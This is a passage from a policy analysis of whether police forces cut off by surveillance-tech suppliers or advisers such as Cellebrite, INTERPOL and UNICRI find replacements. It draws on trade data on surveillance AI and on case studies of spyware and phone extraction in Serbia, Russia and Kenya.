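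Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that question in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They searched company websites and news reports and found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. They then compared these sales with trade in other advanced products, such as robots, to account for pairs of countries that trade heavily in general.

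By this measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. But China is far from the only seller, judging by the average number of purchases per country.

| Buyers | All purchases | From China | From the United States | From other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
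| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

About two thirds of the weaker group's purchases came from countries other than China and the United States. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems. One recorded sale was from Israel to Brazil's Federal Police, which later co-hosted AI-POL's first workshop. CounterPunch's *Normal Intrusions Globalising AI Surveillance* (2019) quotes Feldstein's finding that companies from Germany, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States sell advanced equipment to repressive governments. A police force refused by one Western company can therefore often buy from another.

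The best evidence that Chinese supply is worse is that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Writing in the Taipei Times (2024), three of the researchers say that these governments did not buy more American products in those years, and that purchases from China rose during the unrest, not before or after it. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a version of the research published by the Brookings Institution, adds that China sold more to such countries when they lacked AI investment of their own.

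China therefore seems to be the usual supplier when a government is most tempted to misuse the technology. American companies may keep quiet about sales to autocrats, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out of the comparison. Their data cover purchases, not how police used the technology. They also did not study what governments did after a supplier refused to sell to them, so they did not directly test whether another supplier steps in.

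### Other trainers and partners

Police can get training elsewhere too. In 2022 China's president, Xi Jinping, offered to train 2,000 officers over five years from members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc. Its members include India, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all of which are in AI-POL or CT TECH+, though India is unlikely to accept. At China's police forum in Lianyungang in September 2024, the country's public security minister offered to train 3,000 foreign officers over the following year.

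Emirati companies are also active in Central Asia. Presight, part of the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, supplied Kazakhstan's national supercomputer in 2025 and has worked on a smart-city system for the capital. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, so a non-Western replacement supplier may have a Western shareholder. The Russian biometrics company Papilon lists police in India, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan among its partners, according to a Radio Free Europe investigation republished by The Geopost as *Serbian police used EU funds to buy technology* (2026). The broadcaster could not confirm the list.

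These offers overlap with INTERPOL's. China, Russia and the Emirates are already in Kazakhstan, so INTERPOL would not be letting them in by leaving. But the police would lose a foreign partner that asks them about human rights. How much that loss matters depends on whether the police act on the answers.

### Serbia: what the police used afterwards

Serbia is the best-documented case of a supplier cutting off police customers. Norway's foreign ministry had donated a Cellebrite phone extraction device to the Serbian police through a UN agency. According to SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, the device, made by an Israeli company, can unlock almost any smartphone.

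Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison*, published in December 2024, describes how Serbian officials used Cellebrite's phone-unlocking device. In February 2024, traffic police stopped a journalist, Slaviša Milanov, and took him to a station for alcohol and drug tests, which were negative. Two men in plain clothes then questioned him about his work while he was without his phone. Amnesty found signs that someone had unlocked the phone with Cellebrite's device and then installed NoviSpy, spyware that takes screenshots and can turn on the microphone and camera. Amnesty attributes NoviSpy to Serbia's security agency, the BIA.

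The BIA could also install NoviSpy without Cellebrite. In October 2024 its officers interviewed an activist about an intrusion at a campaign group's office. They asked the activist to restart the phone, and cameras in the room may have recorded the unlocking pattern. The officers installed NoviSpy within about ten minutes of starting the interview.

According to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it had found it "appropriate to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers". It did not name the customers. Amnesty called for all exports of such technology to Serbia to stop until an independent body could control its use.

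In April, two months after the announcement, the interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences, valid until mid-2026, from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year agreement dating from 2022. Cellebrite may have cut off only the BIA or particular police units, or the reseller's contract may have stayed in force. Either way, the ministry did not need a Chinese or Russian replacement, because it could still buy the original product.

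The BIA, which may have been among the suspended customers, knew of another supplier. Leaked documents from 2015 and 2019 show that it had asked for bids on phone extraction software from the Swedish company Micro Systemation, according to A2 CNN's *Serbian secret service has been using suspicious surveillance software for 10 years* (2025). Journalists found no signed contract, so the agency may not have bought the software.

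The surveillance continued. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) reports at least 14 targets since the beginning of 2026, including students, a member of parliament and a local councillor. Police had taken one student's phone during questioning, and it carried a new version of NoviSpy. SHARE does not say how police unlocked it. Another student's iPhone had Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments and that needs no physical access to the phone. In October, Citizen Lab announced on its *Targeted Surveillance* page that Pegasus had also infected the phone of the rector of Belgrade University, who supports the student movement.

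Amnesty had already traced the use of Pegasus in Serbia back to at least 2021, so it did not fill a gap that Cellebrite left. The authorities had several surveillance tools at once, and losing some of their access to one did not stop them. There is no evidence that the suspension made surveillance worse. The criminal complaints over the earlier spyware were still pending in September 2026, so Serbian officials had faced a supplier's suspension but no conviction at home.

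NSO's own vetting did not help. When Amnesty asked about its sales, the company answered that Serbia was "a significantly democratic and free country" because the American organisation Freedom House had scored it 57 out of 100. Freedom House classes a country with that score as only partly free.

### What a departing supplier leaves behind

The Russian case shows that a cut-off can take a long time to work. Cellebrite cancelled its Russian contracts in March 2021, but that June Russian investigators used its tools on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist they had taken off a plane, according to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*. They searched it for the names of his organisation and other opposition figures. A Russian court later sentenced him to four years in prison.

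Cellebrite's tools could work offline, so the company had no easy way to switch them off and could only stop sending updates. Phone extraction relies on security flaws that manufacturers keep repairing, so an extraction tool without updates gradually stops working on newer phones. Cellebrite told Citizen Lab that its old hardware in Russia would now be incompatible with modern devices. That may well be true in 2026, but Pivovarov's phone was less than a year old when investigators opened it. In Hong Kong, resellers reportedly kept supplying the police with updates after Cellebrite had officially left.

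Cellebrite now says it is moving to licences that disable a device when they expire. If this works and resellers cannot renew the licences, a future cut-off would take effect within months.

### Kenya: a supplier that stayed

Kenyan police have also used Cellebrite's software, without visible consequences. Detectives arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who intends to run for president in 2027, on 19 July 2025, less than a month after 19 people died in clashes between protesters and police. The authorities first said they would charge him with terrorism and money laundering over the protest, but charged him with firearms offences instead. They returned his phone in September with its password removed. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports traces of the software dating from 20 and 21 July, when the police had the phone.

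Kenyan police have other ways to monitor critics. Citizen Lab found FlexiSPY, an openly sold spyware product, on two filmmakers' phones, installed while the phones were in police custody. Citizen Lab also cites a Privacy International investigation, which found that Kenya's intelligence service tapped phones without warrants and then tipped off detectives, who repeated the surveillance with warrants. A judge who approved the second tap would not have known about the first. Amnesty has described the security agencies monitoring social media and using digital tools to identify dissenters. Little of this depends on AI, but Cellebrite sells AI software for analysing the data its devices extract, which could help police use one activist's phone to identify others in the movement.

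Cellebrite responded differently in Kenya than it had in Serbia. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* that a spokesman called the two situations "incomparable" and said that "high confidence is not direct evidence". He would not say whether the company would investigate. Strong but inconclusive evidence is usually a reason to investigate, and Cellebrite has customer records that Citizen Lab does not. By June 2026 the company did not appear to have cancelled its Kenyan contracts. In its reply on the Russian case, Cellebrite (2026) maintained that it does not design its technology for surveillance.

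Kenya is also a CT TECH+ state, but no conditions for suspending that support have been published, so Kenyans cannot tell whether Mwangi's case would affect it. The vendor did not withdraw, so the case does not show whether another would have stepped in. The example of FlexiSPY suggests that police would have had other options, though it monitors a phone after someone has got into it and cannot replace a tool that breaks the lock.

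The stricter supplier is not always a Western one. In Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026), a lawyer whose organisation supported a journalist's case says Bavarian police needed a single message from the journalist's phone but extracted his photos and videos and used them to write about his political views. European police use the same tools, often without a clear legal basis, and buyers elsewhere can cite this.

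### Selling tools and giving advice

A vendor's departure can weaken a tool because the vendor controls updates and spare parts. If UNICRI stopped advising the Nigerian police, their cameras and phone extraction devices would work as before, because an adviser controls neither. Its departure would change the advice officers get about their tools and whether they can cite the UN's approval.

Advice can also create demand. The clearest sign in AI-POL is Amit Vasava's account of how he came to champion AI projects at India's CBI. In Serbia, outside help led to further purchases. From 2011 the EU helped the police adopt Papilon's biometric system to meet European standards for exchanging police data. In October 2023 the police spent €1 million of EU money on upgrading it, eight months after the United States had blacklisted the company and two months before the EU sanctioned it. The upgraded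 system can identify people by face as well as fingerprint. The police also spent more than €1.4 million of Serbia's own money on Papilon equipment over four years.

There is less evidence on the other side. Some police chiefs may have followed Cansu Canca's advice to hold back from ambitious systems. Many purchases came well before any advice. Serbia's BIA sought Cellebrite licences in 2015, so it would probably have obtained them without any donation.

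Donors sometimes help supply the tools they advise on, which makes it harder to call their role merely advisory. Montenegro's police got Cellebrite's device with support from the local mission of the OSCE, a European security organisation. Citizen Lab also lists a report that the United States and INTERPOL supplied Cellebrite tools to Ghana, whose authorities have arrested journalists and searched their phones for sources. If the report is right, INTERPOL has provided a surveillance tool to a country whose police it also trains in responsible use through CT TECH+.

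### What a funder can achieve

A funder that leaves can stop paying for abuse and withdraw its name, which matters if the police were using that name to reassure parliament or the public. It can seldom take back equipment or skills, so refusing before delivery is much more effective than leaving afterwards. Refusal works best for tools that few companies make and that need constant updates. For ordinary cameras, the police will probably find another seller. Even then, holding back does not necessarily make things worse, unless the funder's conditions were protecting someone.

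A funder that stays and sets conditions has influence only while it can still withhold something, such as the next licence or course. Norway had little control over a device it had already given away. A donor that paid for a one-year licence could ask each year for the number of phones police had opened, the offences involved and the judges' orders. Police could falsify this information, so someone outside the force would have to check it against court files. The donor must also act on what it learns. A police chief who had seen Cellebrite act in Serbia but not in Kenya could reasonably expect to get away with misuse.

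A funder that stays without setting conditions keeps its contacts and learns things outsiders do not, as UNICRI has about the Nigerian police. Private persuasion may sometimes work, though it leaves little trace. But the funder cannot credibly claim to keep out a worse supplier in countries where that supplier already sells to the same police.
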